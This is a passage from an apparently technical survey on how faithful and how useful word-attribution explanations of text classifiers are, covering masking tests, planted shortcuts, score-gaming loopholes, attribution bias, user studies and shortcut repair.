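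A method no better than random scores 0, and one whose first removal wipes out all the useful information scores close to 100%. These are some of the results:

| RACU (%) | Classifier | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | LSTM | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| | RoBERTa | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB film reviews | LSTM | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
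| | RoBERTa | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | LSTM | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| | RoBERTa | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 (artificial stories with questions) | LSTM | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| | RoBERTa | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No method is best for every task and model. Integrated gradients do best on both kinds of film review, but on SNLI they do best for RoBERTa and worse than random for the LSTM. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness has to be measured for each combination of task and model. They add that integrated gradients take about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, and that these results rarely justify the extra computation. The largest drops in performance usually came within the first 10 or 20% of the tokens, so the methods are better at finding the most important words than at ranking the rest.

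Besides requiring extra computation, retraining produces a new classifier, so the test no longer measures the original one. It shows how well a scoring method works for similar classifiers, but not why a deployed classifier rejected a particular text.

Masking can also leak the correct label to the retrained classifier. The scores are computed for that label, so "bad" tends to be masked in negative reviews and left in positive ones. The classifier can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues observed this most clearly for RoBERTa on bAbI-3, where performance rose slightly after 60% of the tokens were masked. They argue that such leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is, so the −27.9 in the table may understate the method's faithfulness.

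### Classifiers that expect missing words

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid repeated retraining by preparing the classifier for masked text during ordinary training. They leave half of the texts in each batch complete and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0 to 100%, in the other half. Accuracy on complete texts did not fall on any of 16 datasets, but training took roughly twice as long, and on two artificial tasks it sometimes failed to converge.

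They also used a statistical test to check whether masked texts still produced unusual values inside the network, compared with validation texts. Masked texts passed consistently only when the classifier had been trained with masks. Passing the test doesn't prove that the values were normal.

With that classifier, they masked the top-scoring words step by step and measured the area between each method's curve and the random one. The table shows the results for film-review sentences. Signed scores separate words that support the correct label from words that oppose it, while unsigned scores ignore the difference:

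| Area below the random curve (%) | Signed | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | | 12.2 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Erasure | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Search for the best masking order | 56.4 | |

Signed scores get most of their advantage from the same effect that gave "not" its 0.80. Masking only the words that support the correct label leaves the opposing words to push the classifier towards the wrong one, so accuracy falls below its level for a completely masked text. This result is fair if the goal is to find which words supported the label, but it shouldn't count against a method that isn't meant to show whether a word supports or opposes the label.

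The test also favors erasure and the search, because both choose words by masking them and the test measures the effect of masking. The comparison among the other unsigned scores is more useful. Integrated gradients ranks first, plain gradients second and gradient times input last, and the retraining test gave the same order for RoBERTa on this task. On another task, bAbI-2, the two tests gave different orders.

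The main limitation, as with Feng and colleagues' training on reduced inputs, is that preparing an existing classifier changes it. Madsen and colleagues could not show how much their training improved the explanations, because using masking to evaluate the ordinary classifier's would have brought back the original problem.

### Planting a shortcut

All these tests lack an answer key. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, create one by planting a shortcut that the classifier is certain to learn:

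1. Add two made-up tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", to the vocabulary.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the tokens at random places, and set the labels by a simple rule. The new texts make the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first classifier should be almost always right, and the second should do no better than chance.
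5. Score the words with each method and count how many of the top-ranked words belong to the shortcut.

In the simplest version of the shortcut, "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1. In another, those tokens indicate the label only if a third token is also present. In the last, both tokens occur and the label depends on which comes first. The two-token shortcuts imitate real ones like "3 out of 10", which classifiers of film reviews learn to treat as the verdict, and in which the 3 means nothing without the rest of the phrase.

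The classifiers trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of the texts with planted tokens right, while those trained on the original data got 50%. No other words in those texts predict the label, so the first group must have used the planted tokens. The results were similar when Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts that contradicted the original label.

They used sentences from film reviews, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments, some of them toxic. Averaged over the three datasets and three kinds of shortcut, the share of top-ranked words that belonged to the shortcut was:

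| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The ranking of the methods almost reverses between BERT and the LSTM. The size of the gradient, regardless of sign, found nearly every planted token in BERT but did worst on the LSTM. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, did best on the LSTM and tied for last on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

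Some small changes to the methods also affected the results. For BERT, explaining the probability instead of the raw score lowered the result for integrated gradients with the mask baseline from 0.65 to below 0.5. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of measuring its size lowered the result for the plain gradient from 0.98 to about 0.4. Increasing the number of steps in integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

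Testing with only one planted word can also make a method look more reliable than it is. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the shortcut that needed a third token in full film reviews.

Gradient times input works badly on networks like BERT in both the planted test and the masking test. Plain gradients did best in the planted test, but in the masking test they did worse than integrated gradients on RoBERTa. This may be because a planted shortcut consists of one or two tokens that decide the classification, while a real review contains many moderately important words on both sides. Planted tests are good evidence of how well a method exposes shortcuts, but weaker evidence of how well it explains ordinary decisions, where the classifier may behave differently. They also reveal how many words to look for, which nobody knows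 in practice.

### Raising the scores without changing the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built classifiers whose explanations get excellent comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores but are no better than before. Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

Their trick is a second network that recognises whether an input is a complete text, a rationale by itself, or a text with its rationale removed. This is easy because the altered texts look broken. For a complete text, the original classifier answers as usual. For a rationale, the combined system reports full confidence in the label, and for a text without its rationale it reports none. Users would see the same labels and the same explanations as before, but the scores change dramatically. These are the results for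 film reviews, with the top 10% of the words as the rationale:

| Comprehensiveness | Original classifier | With the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words in the altered system score higher than LIME's in the original. The loophole follows from the definitions. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives

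$$\bigl[f(x) - f(x \setminus r)\bigr] - \bigl[f(x) - f(r)\bigr] = f(r) - f(x \setminus r)$$

The classifier's output for the complete text cancels out of the combined score, so the score depends only on the outputs for two kinds of text that users would never submit. A developer can therefore change the score without changing any of the classifier's decisions on text that users do submit.

Few developers would cheat this openly, but training a classifier the way Bassan and colleagues trained their networks can also improve its scores. Comparing two scoring methods on one fixed classifier is therefore safer than comparing the scores of two classifiers.

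Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, which checks explanations with a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked texts. It is meant to catch extractors that encode the label in their choice of words, but two simple encoding schemes still got optimal scores. Training on masked texts therefore did not enable the evaluator to distinguish evidence from an encoded label.

### What the methods highlight when there is nothing to find

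A scoring method always ranks some word highest, even if the classifier has learned nothing. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, used this to test scoring methods for bias. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a redesigned version from 2024, on meaningless strings of 20 tokens with random labels. Some strings contained only full stops and commas. Since nothing predicted the labels, an unbiased method should have been equally likely to give the top score to a token at any position.

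Kamp and colleagues found that attribution methods did not spread importance evenly across strings of full stops and commas. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is an even spread, plain gradients scored 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, where they strongly favoured the first token. Integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. The methods also had a lexical bias, meaning they gave some tokens more importance than others regardless of position. Overall, BERT's explanations had more position bias and ModernBERT's had more lexical bias.

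Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not show which methods favoured particular positions. In the strings of distinct punctuation marks, both scores were close to zero for every method, including plain gradients. The scores were in a sense correct, because no token mattered to these classifiers.

Some of the bias may come from the networks rather than the methods. A network can be more sensitive to its first token even when that sensitivity doesn't help with the task, and a large gradient there would accurately reflect it. But the methods disagreed about the same networks, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods.

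In a second experiment, where the classifiers had something to learn, Kamp and colleagues combined three sentences, each describing a cause and an effect, in all six orders. Both networks recognised causal texts almost perfectly. If position had no influence, the top-scoring word would come from each of the three positions equally often, but for BERT it came somewhat more often from the last sentence. The methods that differed most from the others also tended to have the strongest position bias, which is a reason to be suspicious of an outlier.

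Plain gradients did worst with random labels, but the size of the gradient found almost every planted shortcut in BERT. Both results can be true because a strong cue can override a bias toward certain positions. The bias is most dangerous when the evidence is weak and the reader can't tell whether the top word stands out for a good reason.

Explanations may also be less faithful for some groups of texts than for others. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of sentences that differ only in gender, such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". They tested six scoring methods on five language models, using ordinary and soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. With every method, faithfulness could differ significantly between male and female texts. The differences remained when the models had trained only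 on unbiased data, so Dhaini and colleagues attribute them mainly to the scoring methods.

The classifier's default answer alone could also create the gap. Suppose a classifier that identifies gender gives "female" a probability of 0.70 when the gendered words are missing, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 when they are present. A perfect explanation would then have a comprehensiveness of 0.65 for male sentences (0.95 − 0.30) and only 0.25 for female ones (0.95 − 0.70). Comparing each group's score with the score for removing random words from the same group would help, but it would not remove the effect entirely, because the largest possible drop in probability also differs between the groups.

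### Sufficient rationales as training material

If a low sufficiency score means a rationale contains the important information, rationales with low scores should help train a classifier. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this on four small transformers, using human rationales from six datasets. They trained one set of models to identify the rationale's tokens, and another to direct more attention to those tokens while learning the labels.

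The scores predicted neither outcome reliably. Sufficiency was unrelated to how easily the models identified the tokens. BERT tended to benefit more from guided attention on datasets with better sufficiency scores, but the correlation of −0.49 came from only six datasets and could easily be chance. Guided attention raised BERT's F1 by 14% when the task was to recognise arguments about unfamiliar topics, but the benefit varied with the task and the model.

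For individual texts, the relationship was reversed. Three of the four models with guided attention were right more often on the texts with the highest sufficiency scores, where keeping only the rationale reduced confidence the most. This is partly because Kamp and colleagues measured the probability of the correct label, which is already low when the classifier gets a text wrong and so can't fall much further. They suggest reading the score as "contextual impact", meaning how much the other words contribute. In the invented review, the 0.23 for "not" is exactly what "good" adds to it.

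### What a sound test needs

Any comparison needs a **random baseline**, because it can change the conclusion. In the invented review, there are ten ways to choose two of the five words. The average comprehensiveness of these pairs is 0.35, so the 0.38 for "not good" is barely above chance. Their average sufficiency is 0.42, against 0.00 for "not good", so only sufficiency distinguishes this rationale from a random pair. If the method returns only unbroken phrases, the baseline should also use only unbroken phrases. For the four pairs of adjacent words, average comprehensiveness is 0.30 and average sufficiency is 0.25.

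The selections must also have **equal length**, since longer ones have an advantage on most measures, and the test should cover several lengths.

Finally, the test should use **several ways of removing words**. Deleting "not" from the review produces "the plot was good", a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Masking it leaves a visible gap, and replacing it with "really" produces "the plot was really good". Kamp and colleagues got similar sufficiency scores from deletion and masking in all four of their models, but both methods leave the same incomplete text, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error. In the planted test, the choice of replacement token had a large effect on LIME. For BERT on film-review sentences with the shortcut that needed a third token, Bastings and colleagues measured a precision of 0.88 when LIME replaced words with the unknown-word token and 0.62 when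 it used the mask token.

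## Do extracted phrases help people judge and repair a classifier?

Masking a phrase can show that the classifier used it, but not that the phrase helps a reader. To test that, researchers measure how well people use explanations to judge a classifier, predict its decisions on new texts, or repair it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call this human-grounded evaluation.

### Judging a classifier from its phrases

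Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni worked with two convolutional networks. One labelled Amazon product reviews positive or negative, and the other sorted abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics. Crowd workers, 367 in all, answered questions about the reviews, and 121 graduates and graduate students answered questions about the abstracts. They did three tasks:

1. **Telling a better network from a worse one.** People saw a text to which two networks had given the same label, with each network's top three phrases highlighted, and chose the more reasonable network. The good networks had F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.94, and the poor ones 0.81 and 0.85.
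2. **Guessing the predicted class.** People saw only the three phrases, without the text, and guessed the label. The network had given that label a probability above 0.9.
3. **Deciding an uncertain case.** The network's highest probability was below 0.7. People saw its label, the probabilities and the top phrases for and against, again without the text, and guessed the true class.

Each task used 100 texts from each collection, and the networks had mislabelled half of them. A confident right answer scored 1 and a hesitant one 0.5, with the same amounts subtracted for wrong answers. In the second task, the "right" answer was the network's label, even if the network was wrong. These are the average scores:

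| Method | Better network: reviews | Better network: abstracts | Predicted class: reviews | Predicted class: abstracts | Uncertain case: reviews | Uncertain case: abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME (words) | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
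| Relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text (phrases) | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees (phrases) | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

DeepLIFT is related to relevance propagation and traces the difference from a blank input. The decision trees approximate the network's last layers and return the n-grams tested on the path to the label.

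Nearly every method did poorly on the first task. On the reviews, Grad-CAM-Text scored highest, but its score was not statistically significantly better than that of random phrases. On the abstracts, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT helped when both networks were right, with scores of 0.24 and 0.22 for phrases. People tended to prefer whichever network had more highlighted phrases. This put the decision trees at a disadvantage, because they often return fewer phrases for the better network.

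LIME scored highest on the second task, clearly on the abstracts and narrowly on the reviews. But it scored 0.64 in both collections when the network's label was wrong, not far below the 0.74 and 0.75 it scored when the label was right, so people who saw only its three words often named the wrong class with confidence. Its words therefore help people learn what the network predicted, but not catch its mistakes. On the reviews, phrases from relevance propagation scored 0.45 for right labels and only 0.08 for wrong ones, so a reader could take weak evidence as a warning. The task also gives a low score to a method that correctly reveals a shortcut, because nobody would guess "atheism" from the word "Posting".

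In the third task, people mostly agreed with the network. On the reviews, every method, including random words, scored between 0.47 and 0.60 when the network was right and between −0.40 and −0.55 when it was wrong, so people were probably responding mostly to the displayed label and probabilities. The best result was 0.17, for phrases from relevance propagation on the abstracts. In one case, the network classified a computer science abstract as physics, and the method's evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients". The reader recognised the subject and confidently overruled the network.

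### Predicting the next decision

People who understand a classifier should be able to predict its output on an input they have not seen. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors, the rules that almost guarantee a label, help people do this. Their participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Two of the models predicted income and repeat offending from tables of personal data, and a third answered questions about pictures. None was a text classifier, but the third is the closest because its explanations pick out words in the question. In an example from a similar system, the anchor for a picture of a dog was just "What", because the system answered "dog" even to "What floor is featured in this picture?"

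The students predicted the picture model's answers to 20 questions before seeing an explanation and 20 afterwards. They could say "I don't know", and Ribeiro and colleagues counted precision only over the questions they answered:

| | Precision (%) | Questions answered (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picture, no explanation | 61.5 | 39.8 | 18.7 |
| First picture, LIME | 57.5 | 71.5 | 8.6 |
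| First picture, anchor | 93.0 | 31.9 | 5.4 |
| Second picture, no explanation | 68.4 | 30.8 | 13.9 |
| Second picture, LIME | 76.3 | 54.2 | 11.1 |
| Second picture, anchor | 98.9 | 27.3 | 3.7 |

Anchors made people accurate partly by making them cautious about answering. Multiplying the first two columns shows that students with LIME answered roughly 41% of all the questions about the first picture correctly and 30% incorrectly, while students with anchors answered 30% correctly and 2% incorrectly. The better method depends on how much harm a wrong prediction does. The tabular results were more mixed. After two explanations, precision on repeat offending was 95.8% with anchors and 72.9% with LIME, but anchors were slightly behind on income.

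Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a stricter test and got a less encouraging result. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates about an LSTM that labels film-review sentences and a network that predicts income. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's labels and predicted its labels for new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the model's label and predicted its label for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original decision and then with one.

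Half of the model's labels in these tests were wrong, so students could not succeed by guessing the true label. They also had to answer every question. Before seeing explanations, they predicted the LSTM's label 62.7% of the time. LIME added 1.0 point and anchors 1.7, with margins of error of more than 9 points. A combination of four kinds of explanation added 3.8 points. The clear gains were 11.3 points from LIME on the income data and, across both datasets, 9.5 points in the counterfactual test from explanations that showed a similar training example.

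In one film-review item, the LSTM labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". The edited version began "A teary film", so the anchor no longer applied and gave students no information about the new label, which was negative.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Suppose an anchor applies to one new sentence in ten, and people are right about 95% of those sentences but remain at their earlier accuracy of 62.7% on the rest. Their precision will be 95% in a study that lets them skip the rest. If they have to answer everything, their accuracy will rise only to 65.9%, a gain too small for Hase and Bansal to detect. Hase and Bansal's margins of error were also too wide to show that anchors or LIME are useless on text.

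Asking people which explanations help cannot replace such a test. Hase and Bansal asked the students to rate from 1 to 7 how well explanations showed the model's reasons. For text, a rating one point higher went with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of predicting the model correctly, so the ratings may have been unrelated to how much the explanations helped.

That weakens the evidence for letting users choose the phrases themselves, as they do in *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a tool built for large language models. The user divides a text into segments, and the tool estimates a Shapley value for each one. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini advises a customer who won't eat raw meat against a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare. Scores for whole sentences identified the relevant parts of the text, and scoring smaller pieces such as "signature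 and only dish" separately showed which facts mattered.

Ten people, four of them novices, made explanations with the tool. Four experts then compared these with the output of two automatic methods and chose the human-made ones as most helpful 64% of the time. Boyle and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict the model's answers better. Choosing the segments gives users another way to find the pattern they hoped for. The tool partly guards against this by plotting how the model's answer changes as segments are removed.

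### How readers misread highlights

Even a faithful explanation can fail because people misread the scores it displays. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 review sentences with words shaded in red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been "to the model". The shades were random, so the colour was the only information about importance.

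Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. Longer words also got higher ratings, up to a length of about eight letters, while words in longer sentences got lower ones. Ratings rose gradually over the session. Words with strong positive or negative meanings scored higher too, which suggests that people mixed in their own opinion of what ought to matter. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was hard to see why a full stop would be important. A classifier might well rely on a full stop, in which case this worker would have discounted the evidence.

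The effect of word length reappeared with 25 German speakers on a fact-checking task, and with 60 people who saw shading based on real integrated gradients instead of random values. The other effects appeared in some studies but not others. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length, presumably because longer words no longer had larger coloured areas.

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked whether the shade of "New" changes how important "York" looks. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw Wikipedia sentences with random shades and 36 who saw them with Shapley-based shades. With random shades, a dark word on the left made a moderately shaded word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, while a dark neighbour from outside the phrase made it seem less important. The details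 differed with Shapley-based shades. Jacovi and colleagues therefore question whether explanations should show separate scores for words. Shading "New York" as one unit would avoid this confusion, though they did not test such a display.

Readers also want to know why a word matters. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used explanations of a fake-review detector found highlighted words insufficient by themselves. They suggested fewer highlights, with short notes on why each one was relevant, or highlights combined with a written explanation, though these are again only preferences.

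### Switching off filters

People can also use phrases to change the classifier. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, let them switch off parts of a convolutional network with 30 filters:

1. Collect the n-grams that max-pooling selects for each filter in the training texts, and display them as a word cloud, with larger type for higher scores.
2. Ask ten crowd workers which class the cloud supports.
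3. Disable the filter if the majority doesn't choose the class that the filter's weights support.
4. Keep the other filters fixed and retrain only the final layer.

Disabling a filter means setting its column in a mask $Q$ to zero:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl((W \odot Q)\,m + b\bigr)$$

Here $m$ contains the pooled values, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights of the final layer.

A first experiment tested whether people could judge filters this way. The networks were trained on only 100 or 500 texts, so some of their filters were bad. Disabling the ten filters that people rated highest hurt performance much more than disabling the ten they rated lowest. On Yelp reviews, disabling the lowest-rated ten slightly improved performance.

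The clearest repair was on the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, the source of the "Posting" shortcut. Many of the phrases for atheism were names of people who wrote in the group, such as "Keith" and "Schneider". The workers' votes disabled about 14 of the 30 filters. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects, where those names don't help. A network trained on clothing reviews improved less on other products. One of its disabled filters detected phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in positive reviews but don't explain why the reviewer liked the product.

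The same procedure reduced gender bias in one task and increased it in another. In a network that classifies biographies as those of surgeons or nurses, the workers' votes cut the gender gap in false positives from 0.250 to 0.163 and in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. Bias rose in a detector of abusive language, which tended to treat any mention of women as abusive. The workers had kept filters for phrases such as "these girls are terrible". That phrase is abusive, so the filter looked right, but the filter also responded to "girls".

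A convincing phrase can mislead people repairing a classifier, just as it can mislead people judging one. The workers judged whether the phrases fitted the class, but a plausible phrase can contain a cue the classifier shouldn't use. When one annotator disabled every filter whose main phrases mentioned gender, 18 of the 30 on average, bias fell on nearly every measure, but F1 on the original data fell by 4 points.

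The method does not scale easily. BERT, for example, has 768 features before its final layer, too many for people to inspect one by one. A filter may also respond to both useful and harmful phrases, so switching it off loses both.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, reduced the human work of finding shortcut words in BERT classifiers. They first ranked words by how much attention each received across a dataset. Then they ran the same classifier on a second dataset and kept the words that ranked high in only one of the two. For example, "Spielberg" matters only in film reviews, while "great" matters in restaurant reviews too. This step also keeps legitimate words like "delicious", so they then replaced each remaining word with near-synonyms and kept only the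 words whose replacement changed the classifier's accuracy. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the predicted label from negative to positive.

Crowd workers then judged whether the top 50 words were really shortcuts:

| Share judged to be shortcuts (%) | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 2 | 4 | 32 |
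| Yelp reviews | 18 | 30 | 56 |
| Kitchen products | 78 | 100 | 100 |

The kitchen list consisted largely of brands and utensils, such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". The workers judged only whether a word determines the sentiment of the sentences, so these figures show that the words are bad reasons for a sentiment prediction. The evidence that BERT relied on them comes from the replacements.

Masking the confirmed shortcuts and retraining raised accuracy slightly in some cases. Accuracy on film reviews rose from 71.5% to 72.8% for a classifier trained on kitchen products, and from 73.1% to 74.1% for one trained on electronics. In the other four transfers between datasets, accuracy changed by less than half a point.

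A test on biographies of surgeons and other physicians shows that a smaller gap between groups is not always an improvement. Masking the shortcuts in training reduced the difference in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, but only because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%. Accuracy for men fell from 94.0% to 93.3%.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) instead looks for shortcuts in the word vectors, by comparing each word's nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. A neutral word is probably a shortcut if fine-tuning has moved it close to words that are real evidence for a class. The paper's remedy limits how far fine-tuning can change the model, which prevents such moves without a list of shortcut words.

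### Teaching a classifier with human rationales

People can also mark the right phrases from the start to help train the classifier. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, using a transformer that sorts cancer pathology reports into 69 possible tumour sites. Specialists had highlighted the words that supported the diagnosis, about 14 words in a report of nearly 600. Metzner and colleagues added 96,679 of these rationales to 87,252 full reports as extra training examples. As a control, they added the same number of more full reports instead.

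They used a standard transformer for long medical texts and a version with additional attention to phrases. Macro F1 gives rare and common cancers equal weight:

| Training data | Standard: accuracy (%) | Standard: macro F1 | Phrase attention: accuracy (%) | Phrase attention: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 88.5 | 56.7 | 90.0 | 59.7 |
| Reports and rationales | 88.8 | 57.1 | 90.4 | 61.7 |
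| Reports and more reports | 90.3 | 61.1 | 90.8 | 62.5 |
| Rationales only | 80.1 | 43.7 | 78.0 | 42.6 |
| Reports with the rationales cut out | 88.1 | 55.3 | 90.0 | 57.9 |

More reports helped more than rationales did in every column, probably because the rationales were largely redundant. Removing the highlighted words from the training reports (last row) hardly changed accuracy, so the rest of the report must usually contain enough information to learn the site of the tumour, even though the specialists' phrases were good reasons for the diagnosis. The drop in macro F1 suggests that these phrases matter more for rare cancers.

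Rationales brought the model's attention slightly closer to the words that specialists had marked, though extra reports achieved almost as much on one of the two attention measures. This makes the model's attention more plausible as an explanation, but not necessarily more faithful. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. However, their comparison counts one rationale as equal to one report, even though a specialist who has just read a report to label it can highlight a phrase with little extra work. They agree that collecting labels and rationales together makes the best use of the specialist's effort.
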